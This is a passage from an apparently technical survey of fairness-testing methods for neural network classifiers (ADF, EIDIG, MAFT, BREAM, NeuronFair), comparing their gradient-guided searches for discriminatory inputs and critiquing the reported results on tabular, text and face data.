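In the local phase, the program has a 61.2% probability of picking hours worked and a 13.1% probability of picking country. The other ten non-protected features have a combined probability of 25.7%. A uniform choice would give each feature 8.3%. The program picks hours worked and lowers it from 41 to 40, which gives a second discriminatory instance.

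### Results on tabular data

Zhang and colleagues compared the global phases by giving each method 1,000 attempts, or 600 on the credit data. An attempt is one random draw for Aequitas but one seed with up to ten rounds of changes for ADF, so ADF may check ten times as many inputs. To allow for this, the last column of the table gives the number of attempts expected to succeed if each one consisted of up to ten uniform random draws, calculated from these networks' base rates.

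| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | Symbolic Generation | ADF | Up to ten uniform draws (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 291 | 658 | 680 |
| Census, race | 95 | 139 | 456 | 640 |
| Census, gender | 37 | 54 | 334 | 270 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 142 | 872 | 380 |
| Credit, age | 175 | 247 | 594 | 580 |
| Credit, gender | 47 | 87 | 451 | 330 |

ADF found on average almost nine times as many starting instances as Aequitas, but the advantage mostly disappears against ten random draws. In that comparison, ADF does clearly better on the bank data, somewhat better for gender on both other datasets, about the same for age on both, and worse for race. The two sets of starting instances are not equivalent, because ADF starts from real records rather than random draws. The number of rounds ADF used is also unknown, though Wang and colleagues say that fewer than five usually suffice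 when there is a discriminatory instance near the seed.

The next table covers both phases, with up to 1,000 local trials for each starting instance. The last two columns show the ratio of ADF's hits to those of Aequitas and to the hits expected from uniform sampling with as many trials.

| Dataset and attribute | Distinct inputs | Distinct hits | Success rate | Relative to Aequitas | Relative to uniform sampling |
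|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 491,650 | 256,980 | 52.3% | 43 times | 3.6 times |
| Census, race | 344,162 | 139,179 | 40.4% | 29 times | 3.1 times |
| Census, gender | 259,227 | 47,644 | 18.4% | 16 times | 4.5 times |
| Bank, age | 700,285 | 364,758 | 52.1% | 41 times | 9.1 times |
| Credit, age | 398,209 | 233,664 | 58.7% | 6 times | 1.4 times |
| Credit, gender | 312,919 | 73,497 | 23.5% | 15 times | 2.1 times |

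On average, 40.89% of ADF's distinct inputs were discriminatory, compared with 18.22% for Aequitas. ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs in total, on average, partly because it made far more trials. A method that finds more starting instances also gets more local trials. On the bank data, ADF had 20 times as many starting instances as Aequitas and found twice as many discriminatory inputs from each. In four of the six cases, the number of starting instances contributed more to the difference in totals than the number of discriminatory inputs found from each.

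To compare the local phases alone, Zhang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting instances and generated 1,000 inputs from each. Depending on the dataset and attribute, ADF found 321 to 750 discriminatory instances per starting instance, Symbolic Generation found 210 to 634, and Aequitas found 142 to 448. On average, ADF found 32% more than Symbolic Generation and 2.5 times as many as Aequitas. This is better evidence for ADF's local phase than the totals are, because the methods used the same starting instances and generated the same number of inputs.

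Symbolic Generation has no fixed division between its phases, so Zhang and colleagues compared its overall results with ADF's by running both for 500 seconds. ADF generated 6.6 times as many distinct inputs and found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances. The average success rates were almost equal, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for Symbolic Generation. ADF's lead came entirely from age on the credit data, where its rate was 68% against 57%. In the other five cases, Symbolic Generation was ahead by about a percentage point or less. ADF therefore found more discriminatory instances in this test because it generated inputs faster.

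None of these comparisons includes plain random local search, because Zhang and colleagues ran only the fully directed variant of Aequitas. If ADF beats that variant, the reason may be that gradients help or that Aequitas's learned probabilities make its search worse. Running random local search as well would have distinguished these explanations.

In later measurements on other networks, ADF generally had a smaller lead or found fewer discriminatory instances. Wang and colleagues reimplemented Aequitas under the same search limits as the gradient-guided methods. Their averages imply that ADF found about 14 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas, rather than 25. In 2025, Quan and colleagues ran ADF with the usual settings on their own networks. On the census data, it found 50,331 discriminatory instances for gender, close to the original 47,644, but 45,150 for race, about a third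 of the original number.

Quan and colleagues' results on the COMPAS data contradict the assumption behind the local phase. ADF found an average of 109 starting instances, and about 109,000 local trials raised the average total only to 192. The neighbors of a discriminatory instance in that network are evidently rarely discriminatory. The number of instances the global phase finds also depends on the network. ADF found an average of 361 starting instances in ordinary networks, but only 63 in networks that Quan and colleagues had retrained on copies of the data with the protected values switched.

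### Results on text, with a random control

The text experiments use networks that classify online comments as toxic or not. Zhang and colleagues took about 127,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 313,000 from a competition run by Jigsaw and Google. They trained two kinds of recurrent network, which process text one word at a time, on each collection. They tested each network for four protected attributes (country, ethnicity, race and religion), giving sixteen cases. A seed is a comment that contains at least one word from a list for the attribute, and a counterpart replaces that word with another from the list. The list for country has 160 entries.

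A word can't be changed by one unit, so ADF replaces it with one of its ten closest matches in a table of word vectors, which are lists of 50 numbers that represent how each word is used. Zhang and colleagues call these matches synonyms, but they are often only related words. Their example is a comment about a list of ethnic terms. ADF picks the counterpart in which "Latino" replaces "African". It then replaces "Jews" with "Gypsies", and the comment becomes a discriminatory input. The local phase replaces "many" with "several", and the comment remains one.

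In the global phase for text, ADF chooses the word for which the two members' gradients differ most, measured by the largest component of |g − g′|. This is almost the reverse of the sign rule for tables, and it fits the stated aim of widening the gap much better. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions, each based on an existing attack. Adversarial Sequence Craft (ASC) picks one word and chooses the replacement whose direction best matches the gradient. HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible replacement of every word and makes the replacement with the largest estimated effect.

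Zhang and colleagues also ran both attacks in their original form, on only one member of the pair. For the random control, the program chose both the word and its replacement at random. The table gives the total number of discriminatory instances that each method generated from non-discriminatory comments across all sixteen cases.

| Global search | Instances generated |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | 521 |
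| ASC on one input | 1,758 |
| ADF with ASC | 2,105 |
| HotFlip on one input | 4,198 |
| ADF with HotFlip | 4,947 |

Gradients help the search. Zhang and colleagues report that ADF with ASC found on average 4.40 times as many discriminatory instances as random replacement. Using the gradients of both members of a pair instead of one helped much less, increasing the number of instances found by 22.11% with ASC and 18.18% with HotFlip. The choice of attack mattered more, since HotFlip on a single input found twice as many instances as ADF with ASC, though HotFlip's steps take longer.

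The comments average about 80 words, and few of those words affect the label much, so the random control usually picks a word that makes no difference. On a table with a dozen features, it would be more likely to pick one that matters. The ratio of 4.40 therefore probably overstates how much gradients would add to the global phase on tabular data.

In the local phase, ADF generated on average 2.68 times as many discriminatory texts as random replacement. Of ADF's distinct texts, 91.7% were discriminatory, compared with 82.69% for random replacement. This difference in success rate is too small to explain the ratio. ADF also made more trials, because each method started from the instances that its own global phase had found.

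The results for country on the Wikipedia comments, with the LSTM network (one of the two recurrent types), show how much this mattered. Of the 1,000 seeds, 31 were already discriminatory. The random global phase generated 29 more discriminatory instances, and ADF's generated 131. ADF's local phase then found 145,481 discriminatory texts. That is about 1,110 for each of the 131, which exceeds the limit of 1,000 texts per starting instance, so the original 31 must also have been starting instances.

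| Wikipedia comments, LSTM, country | Random replacement | ADF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting instances | 60 | 162 |
| Discriminatory texts from the local phase | 47,094 | 145,481 |
| Texts per starting instance | 785 | 898 |

ADF's total is 3.1 times the random total, but ADF had 2.7 times as many starting instances, so it found only 14% more from each one. The same calculation gives gains of 5% to 24% for the other fifteen cases, and the average over all sixteen is 12%. Most of the reported local advantage therefore comes from the global phase.

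Gradient guidance can improve only slightly on random replacement when more than four fifths of the random texts are already discriminatory. Gradients could make a larger difference in the local phase on tabular data, where success rates are much lower.

Quan and colleagues tested how the number of starting instances affects ADF on tabular data, keeping the total number of local trials at 100,000. ADF found 17,694 discriminatory instances from 100 starting instances with 1,000 trials each, 21,623 from 200 starting instances, 25,341 from 400, and 27,525 from 500 with 200 trials each. Spreading the same number of trials over five times as many starting instances thus raised the yield by 56%, with no change to how ADF uses gradients.

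## EIDIG and MAFT: reusing gradients, and estimating them from outputs

ADF computes two gradients, one for each member of a pair, in every round of the global phase and every trial of the local phase. On the bank data, it had 872 starting instances and ran up to 1,000 trials around each, so the local phase could require up to about 1.7 million gradients for a single protected attribute. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, proposed EIDIG, which keeps both of ADF's phases but computes far fewer gradients. MAFT, published in 2024, keeps EIDIG's search but estimates the gradients from the network's outputs, so the tester no longer needs the weights. Another tool, BREAM, uses only predicted labels.

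### EIDIG's three changes to ADF

ADF takes the gradient of the loss, and EIDIG takes the gradient of the network's output. The loss J depends on the input x only through the output f(x), so for a network with one output the chain rule gives

∂J/∂x_i = L′(f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂x_i,

where L′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. L′ is the same number for every feature, so the two gradients point along the same line and can differ only in length and sign. The sign rule of the global phase also gives the same result with either gradient, because the two members of a pair still share a label and L′ therefore has the same sign for both. The change saves the pass back through the loss function, to which Wang and colleagues attribute EIDIG's faster gradients, but it doesn't make the guidance any better, except perhaps for misclassified records.

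EIDIG also adds momentum to the global phase. The program keeps a running total of the gradients for each member of the pair. In each round it halves the total and adds the new gradient:

v = g(now) + 0.5 · g(one round ago) + 0.25 · g(two rounds ago) + …

It then applies the sign rule to the two totals. The factor of 0.5 worked best for EIDIG. The aim is to save rounds, since each seed gets only ten.

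Suppose only one feature is moving, and its gradient is 0.4 at value 5 and −0.15 at value 4. The search lowers the network's confidence, so ADF moves from 5 to 4, then back to 5, and repeats this until it stops searching from that seed. With momentum, the total at 4 is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.05, which is still positive, so the search continues to 3.

With a decay of 0.5, the search can cross only shallow traps. If the gradient at 4 were −0.3, the total would be −0.1 and the search would turn back. The weights on all the earlier gradients add up to less than one, so the earlier gradients can outweigh the current one only if at least one of them was larger in magnitude. On a steady approach to the boundary, the gradients usually grow instead, and momentum then makes no difference to the sign. They grow because the sigmoid function is flat far from the boundary and steepest on it. When the protected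 attribute has more than two values, the program may choose a different counterpart in each round, and the second total then mixes gradients from different counterparts.

The third change affects the local phase, where ADF recomputes the probability of choosing each feature before every trial. Changing a feature by one unit hardly alters the gradients, so EIDIG keeps the old probabilities for several trials. Wang and colleagues use an interval of five. In their pseudocode, each failed trial resets the counter to zero and restores an earlier input and its probabilities. The program therefore computes new gradients only after five successful trials in a row, which saves far more than four fifths of the work. The table gives the average interval, (1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p)p⁵) trials, assuming each trial succeeds independently with the same probability p.

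| Share of trials that hit | Trials between updates | Pairs of gradients per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | about 145 |
| 50% | 62 | about 17 |
| 20% | 3,905 | 1 or 2 |

ADF needs 1,000 pairs in every row. Its success rates on tabular data ranged from 18% to 59%, so the lower two rows are typical. So around many starting instances, EIDIG's local phase is close to a random local search with a fixed preference for features that had little effect at the start.

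### What the changes gained

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang report that EIDIG found on average 19.11% more discriminatory instances than the best earlier method and was 121.49% faster, or about 2.2 times as fast. Retraining on the instances it found reduced discrimination by 80.03%, with a limited loss of accuracy.

Later studies clearly reproduce only EIDIG's gain in speed. Wang and colleagues compared MAFT with both EIDIG and ADF, and their averages imply that EIDIG was about twice as fast as ADF but found only about 2% more instances. This estimate is rough because averages of ratios do not divide exactly. On the networks Quan and colleagues tested in 2025, EIDIG similarly found 3% more instances than ADF in less than a third of the time.

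Reusing old probabilities seems to lower EIDIG's success rate. Wang and colleagues found that the rate was slightly below ADF's and attributed this to the inexact gradients in most local trials, while momentum let EIDIG cover more of the input space in the global phase. A comparison by Quan and colleagues supports the finding of a lower success rate. When both tools had the same number of starting instances and the same 100,000 local trials, EIDIG found between 9% and 13% fewer discriminatory instances than ADF. EIDIG's extra starting instances presumably make up for this in a full run.

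EIDIG gives up perhaps a tenth of the local yield but avoids most of the gradient computations, which is a good trade-off for a tester with limited time. The small loss also indicates that the local phase does not require freshly computed gradients.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

A tester who can run the network but not open it can still find out how the output responds to each feature, by changing the feature a little and running the network again. MAFT does this for every feature in turn. Its estimate for feature i is

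g̃_i = (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h,

where f(x) is the probability that the network outputs, h is the size of the change, and e_i is a list of zeros with a one in position i. If the output is one half or less, MAFT reverses the sign of the whole estimate, so that it always describes confidence in the predicted label. Methods of this kind are called zero-order, because they use values of a function and no derivatives.

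The error follows from a Taylor expansion. For a smooth f,

f(x + h·e_i) = f(x) + h·g_i + (h²/2)·c,

where g_i is the true gradient and c is the second derivative with respect to feature i, taken at some point between x and x + h·e_i. Subtracting f(x) and dividing by h leaves g_i + (h/2)·c. The error is therefore proportional to h, and it vanishes wherever the output is a straight line in that feature. Wang and colleagues illustrate the estimate with f(x) = x² at x = 2, where the true gradient is 4. A step of 0.001 gives 4.001. A step of 1 gives 5.

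For n features, the program must evaluate n + 1 inputs, the original and one changed copy per feature. A simple loop runs the network n + 1 times. Wang and colleagues' batched version puts the n changed copies into a matrix, x + h·I with I the identity matrix, and sends all the rows through the network together, so it needs only two passes, one for the matrix and one for x. They describe the number of passes as fixed regardless of n, which is fair for a network on the tester's own graphics card. A remote service that charges by the record would still bill for n + 1 queries for each member of the pair.

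Their experiments cover seven datasets and fourteen combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Dataset | Features | Protected attributes | Inputs evaluated per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | age | 9 |
| Census Income | 12 | age, race, gender | 13 |
| Heart disease | 13 | age, gender | 14 |
| Bank Marketing | 16 | age | 17 |
| German Credit | 24 | age, gender | 25 |
| Student performance | 32 | age, gender | 33 |
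| MEPS15, on medical spending | 137 | age, race, gender | 138 |

The loop version became extremely slow on MEPS15. On the smaller datasets, estimating gradients adds little computation, mainly because EIDIG's local phase needs so few estimates. For example, for gender on the census data, if half the trials succeed, the roughly 17 gradient updates per 1,000 trials need 17 × 2 × 13 = 442 evaluations, while checking the 1,000 candidates against their counterparts needs 2,000.

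MAFT differs from EIDIG only in how it computes the gradient. It takes its clusters, sign rule, momentum and five-trial interval from EIDIG. Any gap in performance between the two tools is therefore a fairly clean measure of the effect of using true gradients instead of estimates.

Papers disagree on whether MAFT counts as black-box. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a code-editor tool for finding fairness faults, classifies it as white-box, along with ADF and EIDIG. On the usual definition that is a mistake, because MAFT uses neither weights nor gradients, but it is understandable because much of MAFT's code comes from EIDIG. MAFT does need the output probability, which many deployed systems do not return.

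### The size of the step

Wang and colleagues tried twelve values of h between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10, in runs with 100 seeds and 100 local trials per starting instance, and repeated each setting ten times. With h at 10⁻⁶ or less, MAFT did worse than ADF. The results improved as h rose towards 10⁻⁵ and then hardly changed up to 10. An analysis of variance showed no significant differences within that range. The average number of discriminatory inputs and the average speed were highest at h = 1 and h = 10, but the success rate dropped noticeably at 10. They recommend setting h to 1.

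The estimate fails at small steps because of rounding. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 40, a typical value for weekly hours, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 0.000004 apart, so adding 0.000001 to 40 gives 40 again. The network then receives the same input twice, and the estimated gradient is exactly zero. Features with small codes can still change by somewhat smaller steps, but the resulting change in the output is soon lost to rounding too.

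When both gradient estimates for a feature are zero, the sign rule leaves that feature unchanged. If all the estimates are zero, the global phase stays on its seed for ten rounds. A random search would move, so the smallest steps can't serve as a random control.

At the other end of the range, the search found as many discriminatory instances with a step of 10 as with a step of 0.0001, even though a step of 10 spans the whole range of v in the worked example and a slope measured over that distance is hardly a gradient. The global phase uses only the signs of the gradient, as Wang and colleagues point out in comparing it with the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The local phase uses the sizes only to set the probabilities for a random draw.

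They also compared the estimated gradients with the true ones directly. For 1,000 seeds from each dataset, or all the records where there were fewer, they computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients,

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. The average was above 0.8 on most of the fourteen benchmarks, with the bulk of the values close to 1. A cosine of 0.8 still corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. It is also a measure that the largest components dominate, while the sign rule gives every feature an equal vote. So it was sensible of Wang and colleagues to compare the search directions and the local probabilities as well, and both agreed about as closely as the gradients did.

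### How MAFT compared with the other tools

The main experiment used up to 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local trials around each starting instance, and its results are averages over three runs. The table shows MAFT's average difference from each of the other tools.

| Compared with | Discriminatory instances found | Instances found per second |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 1,369% more | 28% fewer |
| ADF | 7.9% more | 71% more |
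| EIDIG | 5.6% more | 16% fewer |

Pairwise t-tests found no significant difference between ADF, EIDIG and MAFT in the number of instances, and none between EIDIG and MAFT in speed. This doesn't show that the tools are equal. There were three runs per benchmark, and totals in such experiments differ enormously between datasets. If the tests compared each tool's fourteen results without pairing them by benchmark, a real difference of 5% or 10% would probably not have reached significance. I think the data are enough to rule out that MAFT's search collapses without true gradients. EIDIG was also probably set up properly, since its first author, Lingfeng Zhang, helped refine the experiments.

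MAFT's abstract reports 14.69 times the effectiveness and 32.58 times the efficiency of existing black-box methods, but the two figures use different baselines. The first is the number of discriminatory instances MAFT found relative to Aequitas. The second is its speed relative to Symbolic Generation, measured in the smaller step-size experiment, where MAFT found about four times as many instances. Wang and colleagues left Symbolic Generation out of the main experiment because it took too long.

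MAFT was slower than Aequitas. Aequitas found about 1.4 times as many discriminatory instances per second but only a fifteenth as many in total, so it must have run for only around a twentieth of the time. Wang and colleagues call Aequitas's speed extremely unstable and say that it keeps returning to paths it has already searched. If so, a longer run would not have closed the gap in totals, but they did not try one. As in the tabular experiments on ADF, they also did not include a plain random local search for comparison. The experiment shows that estimated gradients can replace true ones, but not whether the search needs gradients at all.

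### A step of one is a neighborhood search

The recommended step puts MAFT in a different light. With h = 1, the smallest move the search can make, the formula becomes

g̃_i = f(x + e_i) − f(x),

and x + e_i is simply the neighboring input in which feature i is one unit higher. MAFT tries each such neighbor and records how the output changes. This is black-box neighborhood search, a much older idea than gradient-guided testing, and nothing in it requires the network to have a gradient. It would work just as well on a decision tree that outputs probabilities, where the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

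For a search that moves in whole units, the difference is the exact change in output when a feature goes up by one unit, and the gradient only approximates that change. Wang and colleagues instead present the difference as an approximation to the gradient. In the worked example with a sigmoid output, at u = 15 and p = 0, the gradient is 0.0142, but raising u by one unit adds 0.0113 to the output and lowering it by one unit subtracts 0.0181.

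The three figures have the same sign, and the global phase uses only the sign. But MAFT only tries increasing a feature and assumes that decreasing it has the opposite effect. This is reasonable for age bands or hours worked, but it may fail for arbitrary codes, since occupations 4 and 6 may both give a higher output than occupation 5. A smaller problem is that when a feature is already at the top of its range, increasing it makes the network score an invalid record.

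MAFT simultaneously changes every feature on which the two members of the pair agree, which takes it to an input it has not yet evaluated. This also makes it somewhat different from textbook neighborhood search, which would move to the best neighbor it had tried. If the features interact, the combined change can have an effect that none of the single changes suggested.

MAFT's published algorithm also discards model outputs that could reveal discriminatory pairs, returning only the gradient. To estimate the two gradients of a pair, MAFT evaluates x + e_i and x′ + e_i for every feature i. When i is a non-protected feature, these two inputs differ only in their protected attributes, so they form a discriminatory pair if their labels differ. The program already has both outputs needed to check this. On the census data with one protected attribute, each pair of gradient estimates allows eleven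 such comparisons, apart from any that fall outside a permitted range.

This affects the interpretation of MAFT's results, not their validity. MAFT performs about as well as EIDIG by trying neighbors and looking at the outputs, so the success of gradient-guided testing on these tables does not depend specifically on backpropagation. Knowing roughly which neighbors bring both members of a pair closer to the boundary seems to help, and there is more than one way to learn that.

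### BREAM: gradients from a shadow model

Many services return only a decision, not a probability. For these, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the output with 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the other, a remedy they call coarse. The estimated gradient is then zero unless a neighbor has a different label, so the search gets no guidance until it is next to the decision boundary.

In *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models* (2023), Jiang, Shen and colleagues present BREAM, a tool for testers who see only labels, have no training data and can make only a limited number of queries. BREAM trains a small network, called a shadow model, to imitate the target's decisions. It then computes true gradients on the shadow model, whose weights it has, and queries the target only for labels.

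BREAM trains its shadow model, an imitation of the target, with a technique from attacks that steal models. It starts with 500 random inputs, labels them using the target and trains the shadow model on the results. In each of two further rounds, it moves every input slightly along the signs of the shadow model's gradients, labels the new inputs using the target and trains again. If each round adds one new input for every existing one, the first shadow model needs about 2,000 queries, or 4% of the 50,000-query limit that Jiang and colleagues set. Computing gradients from the shadow model then requires no further queries. On BREAM's census data, which has 13 features, MAFT would use the same 2,000 queries to estimate about 71 pairs of gradients.

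The search itself is ADF's, with up to ten global rounds per seed and up to 200 local trials around each hit. BREAM stops searching a neighborhood after 160 failed trials. It can reach this limit only if at most a fifth of the trials succeed.

Jiang and colleagues' own addition was to search by cluster. They drew a large random sample of inputs for each dataset, divided it into four clusters, and found that discriminatory instances were spread unevenly. For race on the census data, the share was 9.4% in one cluster and 0.3% in another. The shares varied less on the credit data, where the highest was about three times the lowest for both age and gender. BREAM therefore divides the inputs it has labeled into clusters, trains a separate shadow model for each, and searches longer where the share of discriminatory instances is higher. Each time the number of labeled inputs doubles, it divides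 them again into more clusters. The other reason for using several shadow models is that a small network can learn a small region from few examples.

The table gives the number of discriminatory instances each tool found with 50,000 queries, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | Symbolic Generation | BREAM | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 932 | 642 | 8,022 | 8,637 |
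| Census, age | 672 | 199 | 9,589 | 8,860 |
| Census, race | 1,307 | 148 | 11,981 | 11,345 |
| Census, gender | 1,362 | 70 | 17,357 | 16,576 |
| Credit, age | 1,609 | 577 | 8,024 | 8,984 |
| Credit, gender | 1,304 | 369 | 15,531 | 16,653 |

Starting from random inputs, BREAM found on average 99% as many discriminatory inputs as ADF, which used the target model's own gradients and real records as seeds. BREAM found on average 10.3 times as many as Aequitas. Jiang and colleagues give this figure as 9.3 times, apparently reporting the increase rather than the ratio.

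A limit on queries favors attributes with few values, because a check for gender takes two queries, while a check for age can take one for every age band. Gender has the highest totals on both the census and the credit data, although discriminatory instances were more common for age in the random samples. The limit also explains the poor results of Symbolic Generation, which has to sample the target model again for each explanation, 2,000 times by default. Jiang and colleagues cut this to twice the number of features, but Symbolic Generation still spent most of its queries on explanations.

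Their samples also permit a rough comparison with uniform random sampling, which they did not run. For gender on the census data, 50,000 queries allow 25,000 checks. Even in the densest of the four clusters, only 4.5% of inputs were discriminatory, so random sampling would find at most about 1,100 pairs. Aequitas hardly improved on that. BREAM found 17,357 instances, and even if that total counts both members of every pair, it found nearly eight times as many pairs as the upper estimate for random sampling.

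It is harder to tell how much of BREAM's advantage comes from the shadow gradients, because Jiang and colleagues did not test a version that kept the clusters and starting instances but took random local steps. They did test the division into clusters, by comparing BREAM with a version that kept retraining one shadow model. BREAM did better in most cases but not for age on the credit data, where they suspect it exhausted some clusters too early.

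The design of the shadow model had little effect on the number of instances found. Three networks with two or three hidden layers gave totals that differed by 2.1% to 9.0%, or 4.6% on average. But these differences are about as large as BREAM's 5% to 8% leads over ADF on the census data. For age, one of the alternative designs found 8,755 instances, slightly fewer than ADF's 8,860.

Training the shadow models takes time, and BREAM took on average 79% longer than ADF to find each new discriminatory instance, though 78% less time than Aequitas. This hardly matters when queries are limited. A more serious limit is that a service's defenses against model theft may also interfere with BREAM, because it gathers information about the target in the same way as model theft.

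## NeuronFair, DICE and causal perturbation: changing what guides the search

MAFT and BREAM obtain gradients in new ways but use them much as ADF does. *NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identified two weaknesses in this kind of search. The gradient can vanish where the network is confident, which leaves the search without guidance, and the search tends to generate nearly identical inputs where the gradient is small. The NeuronFair tool follows differences inside the network instead of the gradient of its output. DICE, from 2023, looks for inputs where different protected values produce many different outcomes. CausalFT, from 2025, keeps the existing search methods and changes which features they may alter.

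### Why the gradient vanishes

In the worked example, the gradient shrank far from the boundary because the sigmoid function flattens out there. For a score s the function is σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and by the chain rule the gradient of the output with respect to feature i is

∂σ(s)/∂x_i = σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)) · ∂s/∂x_i.

The factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) is the slope of the sigmoid, which shrinks almost exponentially with distance from the boundary.

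| Score | Probability | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

A record with a score of 20 is farthest from the boundary, and its gradient is about a hundred million times smaller than at the boundary. ADF's use of the loss doesn't help because, for a confident and correct positive prediction, the usual loss replaces the slope with 1 − σ(s), which shrinks just as fast.

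The global phases of ADF, EIDIG and MAFT use only the signs of the gradient, which are still right when the gradient is small. The search fails when rounding turns the gradient into zero. In single precision, σ(s) rounds to exactly 1 when the score s is above about 17. Every computed gradient is then zero, so the program wastes all its rounds on that seed. MAFT's estimates fail at the same scores, because the outputs it compares both round to 1.

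The simplest fix would be to take the gradient of s, before the sigmoid. This gradient has the same signs and doesn't shrink in this way. Zheng and colleagues did not compare NeuronFair with this fix, so their experiments cannot show whether avoiding the sigmoid would have been enough.

The nearly identical inputs may come from ADF's local phase, with its preference for features that the network almost ignores.

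### How NeuronFair chooses neurons

NeuronFair starts from the activations of the hidden neurons, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each neuron k, the program runs the network on N records and their counterparts and averages the absolute difference in activation:

z_k = (1/N) · Σ |a_k(x) − a_k(x′)|.

It squeezes these averages to between 0 and 1 with the hyperbolic tangent. For each layer, it then plots the share of neurons above a threshold against that threshold. The area under this curve, which is essentially the average squeezed difference, measures how strongly the layer responds to the protected attribute. The program picks the layer with the largest area and sets the threshold where the curve meets the line y = x. Zheng and colleagues call the neurons above that threshold biased neurons.

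For gender on the census data, the second hidden layer had the largest area, 0.7513, and 24 of its 32 neurons counted as biased, so the selection excludes only a quarter of the layer. A large activation difference may also have little effect on the decision. If a neuron uses ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activation difference without changing the network's outputs. However, Zheng and colleagues report that setting the overlapping high-difference neurons to zero reduced discrimination, which suggests that at least some of them matter.

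The search then tries to increase a loss defined on these neurons. For one pair it is

J(x) = −Σ m_k · a_k(x′) · log a_k(x),

where m_k is 1 for biased neurons and for a randomly chosen 5% of the layer, and 0 for the rest. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as computing gradients only for biased neurons, which leaves out the random ones. The program computes the gradient of this loss for both members of the pair and adds the two together, with some momentum. It moves every non-protected feature one unit in the direction of the sum. ADF leaves a feature alone when the two gradients disagree, whereas NeuronFair follows the larger one. The gradient starts at a hidden layer, so it never passes through the sigmoid or the later layers, which also saves time.

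The loss is an indirect way to increase activation differences. If a neuron's activation is 0.9 for x and 0.5 for its counterpart, it contributes 0.053 to the loss. If both activations are 0.1, it contributes 0.230, although they don't differ. The random neurons, which Zheng and colleagues added for variety, can't change much either, because 5% of a 32-neuron layer is one or two neurons, and three quarters of the layer already counts as biased.

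### NeuronFair's results

In the original experiments, NeuronFair's main advantage was in the global phase. The table gives the number of starting instances each method found. The last column shows how many of 1,000 seeds (600 for the credit data) would succeed with up to 40 uniform random draws each, calculated from the share of discriminatory instances that Zheng and colleagues found by random sampling.

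| Dataset and attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | Up to 40 uniform draws (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 261 | 404 | 864 | 690 |
| Census, race | 332 | 459 | 959 | 980 |
| Census, age | 538 | 695 | 974 | 1,000 |
| Credit, gender | 541 | 577 | 599 | 530 |
| Credit, age | 598 | 599 | 600 | 600 |
| Bank, age | 678 | 697 | 999 | 430 |
| COMPAS, race | 745 | 749 | 930 | 560 |
| Medical spending, gender | 650 | 692 | 1,000 | 880 |

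NeuronFair should be compared with 40 random draws because it allows each seed 40 rounds. ADF and EIDIG may have had only ten. Zheng and colleagues write that all methods used the same settings, but also that each earlier method used the settings its own paper recommended. NeuronFair clearly beat the expected result of random draws on the bank and COMPAS data, and beat it by a smaller margin for gender on the other three datasets. For race and age on the census data, 40 random draws should do slightly better than NeuronFair.

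When all the methods started from the same instances, NeuronFair's local phase found only 2.9% more discriminatory instances than EIDIG's and 10.8% more than ADF's. Most of its lead in the full runs therefore came from having more starting instances. For gender on the census data, it found 122,370 discriminatory instances, compared with 57,386 for EIDIG and 33,365 for ADF. On the credit data, where EIDIG already succeeded from almost every seed, NeuronFair found only 6% to 7% more than EIDIG.

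On COMPAS, NeuronFair found 16% fewer discriminatory inputs than EIDIG. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the encoding, which spreads the features over 400 columns that are mostly zero.

NeuronFair reports finding 5.84 times as many instances with a speed-up of 535%, both averaged over all the earlier methods, including the very slow Symbolic Generation. It took 79% as long as EIDIG to find 1,000 instances.

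To measure variety, Zheng and colleagues gave each method the same ten starting instances and generated 100 discriminatory instances from each. They calculated the share of ADF's instances that lay within a small cosine distance of one of NeuronFair's, and divided it by the share of NeuronFair's instances that lay within that distance of one of ADF's. At distances below 0.02 the ratio averaged 1.38, so NeuronFair's instances covered ADF's better than ADF's covered NeuronFair's. The same ratio for Aequitas in place of ADF averaged 6.24. Cosine distance gives most weight to features with large codes, such as weekly hours, so the measure can miss variety in features with only a few values.

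### Faces instead of tables

A photograph has no gender column to change, so NeuronFair changes the pixels instead. Zheng and colleagues tested networks that detect whether an image contains a face, using about 70,000 images with faces and as many without. They attached a gender or race classifier to the detector's image-processing layers and trained only the new part. The Fast Gradient Sign Method then finds a small pixel change that flips the classifier's prediction. This change stands in for switching the protected attribute. NeuronFair adds a second change to both versions of the image and checks whether the detector now detects a face in only one of them.

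On the larger image collection, NeuronFair found 10,578 discriminatory images for gender, compared with 2,895 for EIDIG and 1,087 for ADF. Across both collections and both attributes, it found on average 2.07 times as many as EIDIG and 4.34 times as many as ADF.

These images are weaker evidence of discrimination than pairs of tabular records. A change to an image can alter the gender classifier's output without altering the person's apparent gender. The classifier also shares its image-processing layers with the detector, so the same change may disturb the detector directly. Some of the results may therefore reflect only the detector's sensitivity to small image changes, not discrimination. A control with equally large pixel changes that don't alter the gender classifier's output would help distinguish the two.

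### DICE: counting groups of outcomes

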